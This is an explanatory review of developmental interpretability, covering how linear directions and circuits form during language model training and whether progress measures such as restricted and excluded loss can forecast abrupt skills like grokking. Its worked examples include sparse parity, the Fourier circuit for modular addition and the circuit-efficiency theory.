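# How interpretable directions and circuits form during language model training, and what they predict

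## Directions, circuits and progress measures: the background

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step. Most research into how such models work examines only the finished weights. Developmental interpretability, the field that Kendiukhov (2025) surveys in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, studies how a model's internal parts form during training. Researchers examine copies of the model saved along the way and compare when a recognisable structure appears with when the model first shows the matching skill or trait. A structure that reliably came first could serve as a warning. Whether researchers find one depends a good deal on how they measure both the structure and the skill or trait.

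### Activations and linear directions

A model turns each token of its input into a vector, typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. The numbers that arise along the way are the activations. They differ for every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. These parts do not overwrite the vector they receive. They add to it, so that (leaving aside some rescaling) the vector after layer ℓ is

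h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of each layer's parts. This running total is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a researcher can ask how much one attention head contributed to it, or take that contribution out.

A concept corresponds to a linear direction when, for some vector v in this space, the projection v·h measures roughly how strongly the concept is present in an activation h, and adding a multiple of v to h shifts the model's behaviour to match. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts in this way. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers some. They find good support only for the weak version, since some features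 spread over several interacting subspaces, and they treat linearity as a useful approximation. They also caution that a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests may not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal, which matters when dating the formation of that representation.

Two methods for finding directions are common in this literature, and they can give different results. In an invented model whose activations have only two numbers, three harmless requests produce the vectors (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and three harmful ones produce (2, 0), (4, 2) and (6, 4). The difference of means subtracts the average harmless vector, (2, 2), from the average harmful one, (4, 2), which gives (2, 0). A linear probe is a classifier trained by choosing a vector w and a threshold so that w·h is above the threshold for activation vectors h from one class and below it for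 those from the other. Here training would give w = (1, −1) and a threshold of 1, since every harmful request then scores 2 and every harmless one scores 0.

The two directions lie 45 degrees apart. The difference of means is the worse detector, because the first coordinates of the two groups overlap (2, 4, 6 for harmful requests and 0, 2, 4 for harmless ones), and a threshold at 3 misclassifies two of the six requests. But it is exactly the displacement between the groups, since adding (2, 0) to any of the harmless vectors gives one of the harmful ones. "The harmfulness direction" therefore means the direction found by a particular procedure, and the point in training at which it first appears may depend on that procedure.

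Some methods for extracting directions work only once a model can write coherent text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed differences of means for traits such as malice and sycophancy. They had the model continue texts about a character with the trait and about one with the opposite disposition, used a second model to discard continuations that were incoherent or missed the trait, and took the difference between the average activations on the two remaining sets. This yields no vector for checkpoints that cannot yet write coherently, so, as they acknowledge, a direction could exist before their method can detect it.

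### From reading to intervening: ablation and circuits

A successful probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it. Kendiukhov also notes that a powerful probe can compute the property itself or memorise the labels, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. Control tasks reduce this problem by checking how much a probe could learn without help from the representation, but they do not test whether the model uses the property.

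To test whether a component causes a behavior, researchers intervene on it. In an ablation, they remove the component's output, or replace it with something uninformative, and see what the model can no longer do. Activation patching instead inserts information from another input. For example, researchers record a component's activation while the model processes a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, then insert it while the model processes a prompt about the Colosseum. If the predicted city changes from Rome to Paris, the component plays a causal part in recalling the location.

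A circuit is a set of model components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. Formally, it is a subgraph of the model's computational graph, where the nodes are attention heads, MLPs or features, and the edges are the routes along which information passes. Much of the evidence that a proposed circuit performs the claimed computation comes from interventions, though Barez and colleagues note that an analysis can find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

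### Checkpoints and the gaps between them

Training usually has two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, for example to make it follow instructions or refuse some of them. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment in either phase.

Much of the work on language models relies on checkpoints that others have released. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), all trained on public data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: the random starting weights, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. The other main source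 is OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). According to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), Ai2 saves a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps and has released 267 for one OLMo 2 model.

Even closely spaced checkpoints can miss much of what interests researchers, because it happens very early in training. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) wanted to date the formation of a circuit that copies from earlier in the text. Previous work had found it forming somewhere between 64 million and 3 billion tokens, but the earliest trained OLMo checkpoint available came after 4 billion. Comparing that checkpoint with the random starting weights would show that the circuit had formed, but not whether it formed suddenly or before the skill it supports. They turned to Pythia instead, and trained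 their own models with 30 checkpoints in the first billion tokens. Ai2 has since released an early-training series for a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses. The series has 37 checkpoints over roughly the first 76 billion tokens, so neighbouring checkpoints are still about 2 billion tokens apart.

A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from a model whose training was planned to end at that token count. *EvoLM* (2025) compares models trained from start to finish on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at those counts from a run of 160 billion. The checkpoints did consistently worse on general tasks and on mathematical reasoning. When a skill appears in a long run therefore depends on that run and its schedule, and a shorter run might show the skill after fewer tokens.

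### The correspondence problem

A series of checkpoints is not enough to follow a direction through training. Training does not fix which direction represents a given meaning, so a direction found at one checkpoint may not represent the same thing at another.

Suppose that at an earlier checkpoint of the invented model, the harmless requests had the same vectors as at the end of training, while the harmful ones had (0, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 6). The classes would be just as easy to separate as in the final model. But the final probe, w = (1, −1) with its threshold of 1, gives the harmful requests a score of −2 and the harmless ones 0, so it labels all six harmless and does no better than chance. A researcher who relied on it would conclude that the concept had not formed yet. Fitting a new probe at every checkpoint avoids this mistake, but each probe finds whatever works best at that checkpoint,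 which may not be what the finished model uses. A third approach, used by crosscoders, is to learn one shared set of features for several checkpoints.

An early version of a direction can influence a model's behaviour even if it differs substantially from the final version. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their persona vectors across the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B and found that the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the early and final vectors were related but far from identical. Adding the early vectors to the activations of the fully trained model still shifted its behaviour towards the trait. Cosine similarity and causal effect gave different impressions of how fully the direction had formed,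 so a study that reports only one of them is incomplete.

Circuits have a similar problem. Barez and colleagues report that other heads can replace the ones that carry out an algorithm while the algorithm itself persists.

### Why a smooth loss can hide sudden changes

Measuring a model's behaviour during training takes as much care as measuring its internals. The standard measure is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. The loss averaged over all text usually falls smoothly, but the model may not acquire each skill smoothly.

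In a simple example, a model learns five skills, each needed for a different share of the text. The loss on text that needs a skill is 1 before the model learns it and 0 afterwards. The model learns more common skills sooner.

| Training step | Skill A (40% of text) | Skill B (24%) | Skill C (16%) | Skill D (12%) | Skill E (8%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
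| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

At these checkpoints the last column looks like an ordinary learning curve, steep at first and then flattening. Skill D goes from nothing to perfect between steps 4,000 and 8,000, but the average drops by only 0.12. More frequent measurements would still reveal the jumps with five skills, but with thousands of skills each jump would be too small to see in the curve.

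Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory. They suppose that a model learns indivisible units, which they call quanta, in order of usefulness, and that the k-th quantum helps on a share of the data proportional to k^−(α+1) for some positive constant α. Learning a quantum lowers the loss on that share from b to a. After the model has learned n quanta, its loss exceeds the floor of a by (b − a) times the combined share of the quanta it hasn't learned. That combined share shrinks in proportion to n^−α, so the excess loss follows a smooth power law even though the model learns each quantum in a jump. If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its share of the data, the excess loss after S training steps falls as S^(−α/(α+1)).

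They checked the theory on a toy problem with 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd number of ones. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the mean loss fell smoothly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured this contrast across 64 similar tasks and found that the fall in the weighted average was 22.6 times as broad as the median task's own transition.

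The case for real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across language models of increasing size. A few tokens showed a single sharp drop, but most improved at several sizes. They call the latter tokens polygenic, meaning that many quanta each contribute a little. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a gradual curve could come from many small jumps or none. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra offer some support for many small jumps in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025). They trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by the shape of their loss curves, which picked out the digit positions and nothing else. The skill of carrying a digit appeared only when they also split each example's loss by direction of movement in weight space.

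*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, and proposes a "domino" model in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of steps. Skills are discrete in both models, but the models differ in when those skills are learned.

### Progress measures, lead time and forecasts

If a skill appears abruptly, its test score gives little warning, but the internal mechanism behind it may develop more gradually. In grokking, a small network generalises long after it has fitted its training data perfectly, and the circuit responsible grows while the test score is still flat. A progress measure is a number that tracks this kind of growth. It must change smoothly as the mechanism forms, change before the behaviour does, and have a causal link to that behaviour.

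A progress measure should change smoothly, because a quantity that jumps at the same checkpoint as the skill gives no advance warning. Smoothness alone is not enough, since the number of training steps also rises smoothly before every skill appears, and the overall training loss falls whether or not a particular skill follows. The measure must also be causally linked to the skill. Ablating the underlying mechanism in the finished model can show that the behaviour depends on it there. To support the stronger claim that the mechanism's formation caused the behaviour, researchers must intervene during training and check whether the behaviour then appears later, earlier or not at all.

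Lead time is the number of steps or tokens between a change in the internal measure and the change in behaviour. Calculating it requires a rule for what counts as a change in each, and its precision is limited by the spacing between checkpoints. Suppose a run has checkpoints every 1,000 steps, the internal measure is first above its threshold at step 3,000, and the skill is first present at step 5,000. The measure crossed its threshold between steps 2,000 and 3,000, and the skill appeared between steps 4,000 and 5,000, so the lead time is anywhere from 1,000 to 3,000 steps.

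Whether an internal score appears to change before behaviour does can also depend on which behavioural score is used. In a model that Aoyama and colleagues tracked, the internal scores for copying heads rose slightly before copying accuracy did. But accuracy counts only the cases where the correct token ranks first, so it does not change when that token rises from 50,257th place to second. The average rank of the correct token, also a behavioural score, changed at about the same time as the internal scores.

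Researchers can choose a measure before or after they know the outcome. In retrospective use, they work out the mechanism in the finished model, define a number that captures it, and compute that number on earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede behavioural ones is retrospective. Such evidence can establish the order of events and explain why a skill arrived when it did, but it cannot show that anyone would have known which number to watch. In prospective use, researchers fix the measure, its threshold and the predicted outcome before the outcome is known. They also have to count false alarms, which are runs where the measure moves but the behaviour never follows. A study that begins from a model known to have the skill will not include any such runs.

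## Sparse parity and modular addition: measuring a circuit before it shows in the test score

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) introduced progress measures, which track learning before it shows in the test score. They were studying sparse parity, a logic puzzle that small networks learn abruptly. Soon afterwards, other researchers worked out the complete algorithm inside a network trained on modular addition and measured how it developed during training. Both tasks are far simpler than language, but they are among the few where researchers can state exactly what the network has to learn and check whether it is getting closer.

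### Finding a few relevant bits

In the sparse parity task, each input is a string of n bits, written as +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of those bits. The k bits are the same for every input, but nothing in the data marks which ones they are. With n = 50 and k = 3, the label might be x_4·x_17·x_31, which is −1 when an odd number of those three bits are −1. Michaud and colleagues used similar subtasks to test their theory of discrete skills. Here there is only one task, and the hard part is finding the right three bits among 19,600 possible triples.

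In sparse parity, a partly correct guess predicts the label no better than chance. For example, the product x_4·x_17·x_20 contains two of the three relevant bits, but over random inputs it agrees with the label exactly half the time, as does a product of three irrelevant bits. A method that tests triples by their correlation with the label therefore learns almost nothing about which bits are relevant until it tests the right triple.

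Ordinary training still solves the task. Barak and colleagues tried 15 network configurations on inputs of up to 30 bits, with up to four of them relevant. For every combination they tested, there was a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Each step used fresh random inputs, so the networks had no fixed set of examples to memorise. In most configurations, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly to zero.

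Several observations count against the idea that training wanders at random until it hits the solution. In a random search, every attempt has the same chance of success, so the first success is most likely to come on the first attempt. Some runs should therefore finish very early, but none did in over a million trials. Runs that shared their initial weights but saw different data took similar amounts of time, which suggests that the starting point mattered more than which data a run happened to see. If the search were random, a very wide network should also act like many searches in parallel and succeed sooner, but networks with up to three million neurons showed no such speed-up.

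Barak and colleagues argue instead that the gradient favours the relevant bits from the first step. A case with five bits is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the label is y = x_1·x_2, and a single neuron outputs the sum of the five bits when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and the loss is −y times the output. The expected gradient for weight i is then

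−E[ y · x_i · 1(sum > 0) ],

where the last factor is 1 when most of the bits are +1 and 0 otherwise. For the relevant weight i = 1, the product y·x_1 reduces to x_2, because x_1 squared is 1. A single bit has a fair amount to do with which way the majority falls, and the expectation is 3/16. For the irrelevant weight i = 3, the product is x_1·x_2·x_3, which is less closely related to the majority, and the expectation is −1/16. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore raises each relevant weight by 3η/16 and lowers each irrelevant one by η/16. This neuron could never compute the parity by itself, but the change in its weights already picks out the right two bits.

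They call the difference between the two kinds of correlation a Fourier gap. For a neuron of this type, the gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2) as n grows, so a learner needs on the order of n^(k−1) examples to detect it above the sampling noise. This explains why training takes so long, but not yet why the error curve stays flat.

For that they analysed an idealised network exactly. It receives its bits in k equal groups, with one relevant bit in each, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. On average, only the relevant weights change, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other groups. With three groups and all weights starting at 1, every relevant weight v follows

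dv/dt = v², so v = 1/(1 − t).

The value of v reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9, and it becomes infinite at t = 1. If each group has 10,000 bits, the irrelevant terms in a group add up to a random total, typically around 100 in size, and the relevant term has little influence on the sign of the sum until it is of comparable size. The network's error first drops below 49% when v is about 35, 97% of the way through training, although the relevant weights have been growing throughout without any plateau. Barak and colleagues prove that for k of at least 3, the share of training this network spends above 49% error approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

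Their hidden progress measure follows from the same picture. If w_t is the vector of weights after t steps, the measure is

ρ = ‖w_t − w_0‖_∞,

the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. In a network with many neurons, the maximum runs over all the weights in the first layer. The reasoning treats each weight as a random walk. Noise moves it by about σ√t over t steps, while a steady push of β per step moves it by βt. If β is a hundredth of σ, the push has contributed a tenth as much as the noise after 100 steps, but ten times as much after a million. In the plots, ρ climbs during the plateau in a way that clearly differs from its course in a network trained on noise.

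One advantage of ρ is that it can be computed without knowing which bits are relevant. But noise also makes ρ rise, so the warning comes from the shape of its curve rather than any particular value, and Barak and colleagues do not attempt to describe that shape mathematically. They also define "progress measure" broadly, as any function of the state of training that helps to predict the time remaining. For some algorithms, even the number of steps so far counts.

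Two further results limit how widely this account applies. The convergence proof for ordinary two-layer networks needs batches of around n^k examples, large enough for the relevant bits to emerge in a single step, but the experiments succeeded even with one example per batch. The plateau also depends on the architecture. In wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the k-th power, the error on the same task fell steadily from the beginning.

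### Grokking

When Barak and colleagues trained networks on a small fixed set instead of a stream of fresh inputs, some networks fitted that set first and generalised only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had described this pattern earlier the same year in *Grokking* and named it grokking.

"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" describes a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters, trained to fill in the gaps in tables of operations such as modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, which could learn about it only from the equations it appeared in. In the paper's best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half of all pairs in the training set, accuracy on the training pairs became nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the remaining pairs barely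 improved for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level.

The delay before the network generalises depends heavily on the amount of training data. For an operation that composes permutations of five objects, the median time to generalise grew by 40% to 50% for each percentage point of data removed, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table. With larger training sets, the training and test accuracy curves stayed closer together. Of the techniques tested, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, had the largest effect. It more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most of the others. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

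Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition. The numbers lay around a loop, and repeatedly adding 8 traced a path along it. This hinted at what the network had learned, but they did not work out how the network used this arrangement.

### How a small transformer adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked it out for a simpler model. They trained a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons, to add modulo 113. It reads two numbers a and b followed by an equals sign, and outputs a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. The training set was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and every step used all of it, so one epoch (a full pass through the training data) is one step. They set weight decay to 1 and trained for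 40,000 epochs. The network soon fitted the training pairs but generalised to the rest only after around 10,000 epochs.

The network's algorithm turns addition into rotation. For a whole number k, let ω_k = 2πk/113, and place each number a on a circle at the angle ω_k·a. Adding 113 to a rotates its point by k full turns, so numbers that are equal modulo 113 land on the same point, and the network needs no separate step to wrap the sum around. The steps below use a = 50, b = 80 and k = 14 as an example, where the correct answer is 130 − 113 = 17.

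1. The embedding, which gives each token its starting vector, represents a and b by the cosines and sines of their angles. Here 50 lies at 70.1 degrees, with cosine 0.34 and sine 0.94, and 80 lies at 328.1 degrees, with cosine 0.85 and sine −0.53.

2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values together and combine the products according to two trigonometric identities:

 cos(ω_k(a+b)) = cos(ω_k a)·cos(ω_k b) − sin(ω_k a)·sin(ω_k b)

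 sin(ω_k(a+b)) = sin(ω_k a)·cos(ω_k b) + cos(ω_k a)·sin(ω_k b)

 The results are 0.79 and 0.62, which correspond to an angle of 38.2 degrees. The number 17 lies at the same angle.

3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute

 cos(ω_k(a+b−c)) = cos(ω_k(a+b))·cos(ω_k c) + sin(ω_k(a+b))·sin(ω_k c).

For a given c, cos(ω_k c) and sin(ω_k c) are constants, so this is a weighted sum of the two values from the previous step. The sum equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is less than 1 for every other c.

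4. The network repeats this for several values of k and adds up the results to get the logit for c.

A single frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right one. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, some of the scores for 50 + 80 are:

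| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The five waves peak together only at 17. Of the 112 wrong answers, 1 and 33 come closest, each falling 2.41 short.

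The multiplication in step 2 is the least obvious part, since most operations in a transformer are additions. Attention can multiply because a head scales the information it copies from each position by its attention weight on that position. In this network, a head's attention weight on a is roughly one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. The copied information also consists of waves, so the head's output contains products of waves. Two of the four heads do this for one frequency each, and the other two mainly amplify the key frequencies.

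### Evidence that the network uses this algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first examined the weights connecting the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. If the account is right, this neuron-to-logit map should need only ten directions in the space of neuron activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each key frequency. A sum of ten such terms reproduced the map with a residual under 0.55% of its overall size. When they projected the neuron activations onto each direction, a single wave in a + b at the predicted frequency explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. These are linear directions in the usual sense, but each represents the cosine or sine of a sum rather than a concept such as harmfulness.

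The individual neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

They then tested this explanation by intervening on the network. The unmodified network had a loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and a network that gave all 113 answers the same score would have a loss of 4.73.

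| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing the ten directions makes the network do worse than if it had no information, while removing everything else makes it do slightly better, presumably because the rest of its output is a small amount of noise. Interventions rarely separate what matters from what doesn't so cleanly, which is a large part of why the case became a reference point.

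Four more networks with the same design but different seeds also used the algorithm, each with its own set of three or four key frequencies. So did every network that generalised after training with weight decay at other depths, primes and amounts of data. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies the same read-out analysis to an image-generating model that does modular addition on pictures, and finds the trigonometric identities there too. Researchers disagree somewhat about the best level of description. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) cites a recent claim by McCracken and colleagues that MLPs and transformers share a more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder problem.

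### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures to measure how much of the circuit was already present at earlier checkpoints. For both, they first compute the logits for all 113 × 113 pairs at a given checkpoint, then apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which rewrites the logits as a sum of waves in a and b.

Restricted loss is the loss computed after setting every wave to zero except the constant term and the terms that make up cos(ω_k(a+b)) and sin(ω_k(a+b)) at the five key frequencies. It estimates how well the network would do with only the Fourier circuit. The paper does not specify which pairs it averages over, though it compares the result with the test loss.

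They compute excluded loss the opposite way, removing the key frequencies and keeping all the others, and they use only the training pairs. A network that has memorised its training pairs should spread the stored information over many frequencies, so removing a few should hardly raise the loss. If the network instead gets its training answers from the Fourier circuit, removing the key frequencies should raise the loss a great deal.

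The logits can be treated as a sum M + F, where M comes from memorisation and F from the circuit. Restricted loss measures F alone and falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss measures M alone on the training pairs and rises as the network comes to depend on F. Ordinary training loss measures M and F together, so it cannot show a gradual shift from one to the other. The split is approximate because some of what the network has memorised will fall on the key frequencies.

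### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Over the main training run, the measures moved as follows.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | begins to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

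During memorisation, excluded loss falls along with training loss. The network is learning its training pairs without using the key frequencies, and it gets almost all the other pairs wrong.

During circuit formation, the training loss stays flat, but the rise in excluded loss shows that the network relies less and less on memorised answers. The sum of its squared weights falls at the same time. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay. The Fourier circuit can reach the same training loss with smaller weights because it stays the same size however many training pairs there are, while a memorised solution has to store something for every pair.

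The test loss does not improve yet because M is still there. M supports the right answer on training pairs, but on unseen pairs it adds more or less arbitrary amounts to all 113 logits. Suppose that for some unseen pair the circuit puts the right answer 4 points ahead of every other, while M puts one of the wrong answers 6 points ahead of the right one. The network then gets the pair wrong by 2 points. If M gradually shrinks by half while the circuit stays the same, the 6 points drop to 3, and the network gets the pair right by 1 point.

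Cleanup does roughly this for all the unseen pairs at about the same time. Once the circuit handles the training pairs well, the memorised part does little to lower the training loss but still adds to the sum of squared weights, so weight decay removes it. That sum falls sharply in this phase, and the weights become concentrated on a few frequencies. The circuit also keeps improving after epoch 9,400, as the continued fall in restricted loss shows.

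Changes to the training set-up support this account. Without weight decay, the network did not generalise and excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Weaker weight decay delayed generalisation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, the networks could still grok, but with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights they never did. However, weight decay affects every weight, and no experiment blocked the Fourier circuit alone during training to see whether generalisation then failed. The million-step run by Power and colleagues also generalised without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suggest that instabilities in the optimiser can have a similar regularising effect, and there are several rival theories of why grokking happens.

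Two 2026 papers on simpler networks agree that the useful structure forms before test accuracy rises, but they describe the delay differently. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also divides grokking into three stages, in which weight decay removes unneeded frequencies from a solution that already contains the right ones. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) attribute the delay to the output layer. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 31, and decided before running any of them to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. Over that period, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%, while every training pair stayed correct and the training loss varied by less than 8%. At each checkpoint they also fitted a new output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs. It reached 90% accuracy on unseen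 pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did.

In these networks, the hidden layer could support the right answers well before the output layer used it. The training method takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, unlike the method Nanda and colleagues used. The delay may therefore have different causes in the two settings.

### Explanation and forecast

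Judging by the phase boundaries, restricted and excluded loss began to change about 8,000 epochs before test loss did, a long lead in a run where the network generalised by epoch 14,000. But Nanda and colleagues drew those boundaries after the run had finished, and both measures depend on key frequencies that they identified from its final weights. Different seeds lead to different key frequencies, so someone watching a new run at epoch 5,000 would not know which of the 56 possible frequencies to keep or remove.

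As a partial remedy, they suggest in a footnote computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. The curves look broadly similar, and this version could be computed during training. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan avoid the problem with their own measure, the Fourier fraction, which is the share of the variation in the hidden activations that depends only on the sum a + b, whatever the frequency. They average each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same sum, then divide the variation among these averages by the total variation. The Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 over the window in which their networks generalised.

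Both versions still require someone to know what kind of solution to look for. The Fourier fraction requires knowing only that the answer depends on a + b, which is obvious for addition but has no counterpart in most of what a language model learns. Excluded loss requires a full account of the mechanism, which Nanda and colleagues say took significant manual effort for one small network on one task. They list this as a limitation and call for automated analysis or task-independent measures.

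False alarms are another problem. Nanda and colleagues repeated the full circuit analysis only on networks that had generalised, although excluded loss correctly stayed flat in their run without weight decay. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained on heavily mislabelled data keep much of the periodic structure of the addition algorithm but never generalise. Idealised models built from the structure inside networks with 0.40% accuracy reached 95.8%, though some of that accuracy must come from the idealisation, since the researchers supplied the clean wave shapes themselves. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. A monitor that responded to the periodic structure would have wrongly predicted that these networks would generalise.

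The measures also don't predict when the jump will come. All five of the main networks finished memorising after about 1,400 epochs, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times in each. Nanda and colleagues write that they "lack a general notion of criticality", meaning a value of some measure that shows the change is imminent. Restricted loss falls for thousands of epochs before the test loss does, and its curve bends only when the test loss is already starting to drop. A researcher who saw restricted loss falling at epoch 5,000 could have said that a general solution was forming, but not whether the network would start to use it on unseen pairs in 1,000 epochs or 10,000.

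## Forecasting when a small network will generalise

During the plateau before grokking, training and test accuracy look the same in a network that will soon generalise and in one that never will. For modular addition, restricted and excluded loss help distinguish the two, but only once researchers know the network's algorithm. Researchers have proposed theories of grokking to explain which networks will generalise at all, and several papers from 2026 propose warning signals that require no knowledge of the mechanism. The five 2026 papers discussed below are preprints that name no journal or conference, so they have probably not been peer reviewed.

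### Two circuits competing under weight decay

In *Explaining Grokking through Circuit Efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) built a general theory on Nanda and colleagues' point that the Fourier circuit, unlike a memorised solution, does not grow with the training set. They assume that a network can fit its training data with either a memorising circuit, which it learns quickly, or a generalising circuit, which it learns slowly. The generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it gives the right answer a larger lead over the other answers for the same sum of squared weights.

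With weight decay, training in effect minimises

training loss + (α/2)·‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α is the strength of the decay. Once the network has memorised the training pairs, it can lower this total by switching to the generalising circuit.

Weight decay favours the switch only when the training set is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the generalising circuit always needs squared weights totalling 200, while memorising needs 0.1 per training pair. With 3,000 pairs, memorising needs 300, so weight decay favours the generalising circuit. With 1,000 pairs, memorising needs only 100, so weight decay favours memorising. The two totals are equal at 2,000 pairs, which is the critical dataset size.

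Varma and colleagues derived several predictions from this theory before testing them on modular addition. Two described behaviour that nobody had reported, the first of which was ungrokking. If a network that has already grokked continues training on fewer pairs than the critical size, a memorising circuit can fit those pairs with smaller weights than the general solution needs. Weight decay should then gradually replace the general solution with memorisation, even though the network already answers every remaining pair correctly. Test accuracy did fall in this way, and the drop appeared around a particular dataset size. The strength of weight decay had little effect on final test accuracy, as the theory predicts, because changing it scales the penalty on both circuits equally.

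The second was semi-grokking. Close to the critical size, neither circuit has a clear advantage, so a network might end up with some of each. Varma and colleagues found runs where test accuracy rose after a long delay but stopped well short of 100%.

The theory also explains why grokking takes longer with less data, since the generalising circuit's advantage shrinks as the dataset gets closer to the critical size. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) trained one network at each of four dataset sizes on multiplication modulo 97. The network trained on 20% of the pairs took 15,800 steps to generalise, the one trained on 30% took 3,800, and those trained on 40% and 50% each took about 3,000.

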